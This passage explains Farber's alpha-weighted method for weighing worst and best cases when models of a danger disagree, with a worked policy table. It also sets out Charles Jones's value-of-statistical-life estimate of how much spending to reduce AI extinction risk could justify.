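Economists call a situation ambiguous when the true probabilities are unknown, and most people dislike ambiguity. In a classic experiment, one urn holds equal numbers of red and blue balls and another holds an unknown mixture. People prefer to bet on the first urn whichever colour they must bet on. This is inconsistent, because the second urn can't be less than half red and also less than half blue. Farber thinks this caution is more reasonable outside the laboratory, because if two models of the same danger produce very different results, the real situation may differ from both.

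One formal method he describes lets a decision-maker give a weight, α, to the worst expected outcome and the remaining weight to the best:

score = α × worst expected outcome + (1 − α) × best expected outcome

When α equals 1, this rule means choosing the option whose worst case is least bad. Farber considers that crude when precaution is expensive. A smaller α also gives weight to the benefits that precaution might prevent.

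In one of his examples, two models of a danger predict expected harms of $1 billion and $10 billion. Suppose, to continue with invented numbers, that a policy costs $2 billion and halves the harm under either model:

| | Optimistic model | Pessimistic model |
|---|---|---|
| No policy | $1 billion | $10 billion |
| With the policy, including its cost | $2.5 billion | $7 billion |

At α = 0.5, the score is $5.5 billion without the policy and $4.75 billion with it, so the policy is better. The two options are equal at α = 1/3, so anyone who gives the worst case more than a third of the weight should adopt the policy. This comparison doesn't require estimating how probable either model is.

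The main objection is that the choice of worst case can determine the result. If somebody adds a third model with an expected harm of $100 billion, the policy becomes worthwhile for any α above about 3%, however unlikely that model is, because the method ignores how likely each model is. For AI, where the worst proposed case is human extinction, almost any precaution would count as worthwhile. An agency would need a rule for which scenarios are plausible enough to include, and would then have to judge probability again. Farber acknowledges that decision science has no agreed solution for uncertain catastrophes, but presents these methods as better than an unstructured discussion.

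### How much spending extinction risk could justify

The economist Charles Jones bases his estimate in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025) on the value of a statistical life, which economists derive from how much people pay to avoid small risks of death, or how much extra pay they demand to accept them. American agencies use values of around $10 million. At that value, avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than the United States produces per person in a year. Spread over 20 years, that amount would justify spending about 5% of national income annually to eliminate the risk.

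Jones compared this with the Covid-19 pandemic, when the United States gave up about 4% of its output to deal with a mortality risk of roughly 0.3%. He then built a model in which spending lowers the risk from AI but may not eliminate it. In most of the cases he tried, spending at least 1% of national income a year was justified, even if people placed no value on future generations.

A break-even calculation gives the smallest reduction in risk that would justify the cost of such a programme. One per cent of American income is roughly $300 billion a year. The deaths of all 340 million Americans, valued at $10 million each, would be a loss of $3,400 trillion, so to break even the spending must lower the annual probability of extinction by about 0.009 percentage points, or 1 in 11,000. If the risk is 1% over 20 years, the programme has to remove a little under a fifth of it.

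The calculation's main weakness is that nobody knows whether spending $300 billion a year would remove a fifth of the risk or almost none. Jones varied the effectiveness of spending in his model because there was no good measurement of it. The value of a statistical life shows how much people might pay for safety if they could buy it, but not whether a particular programme would deliver it.
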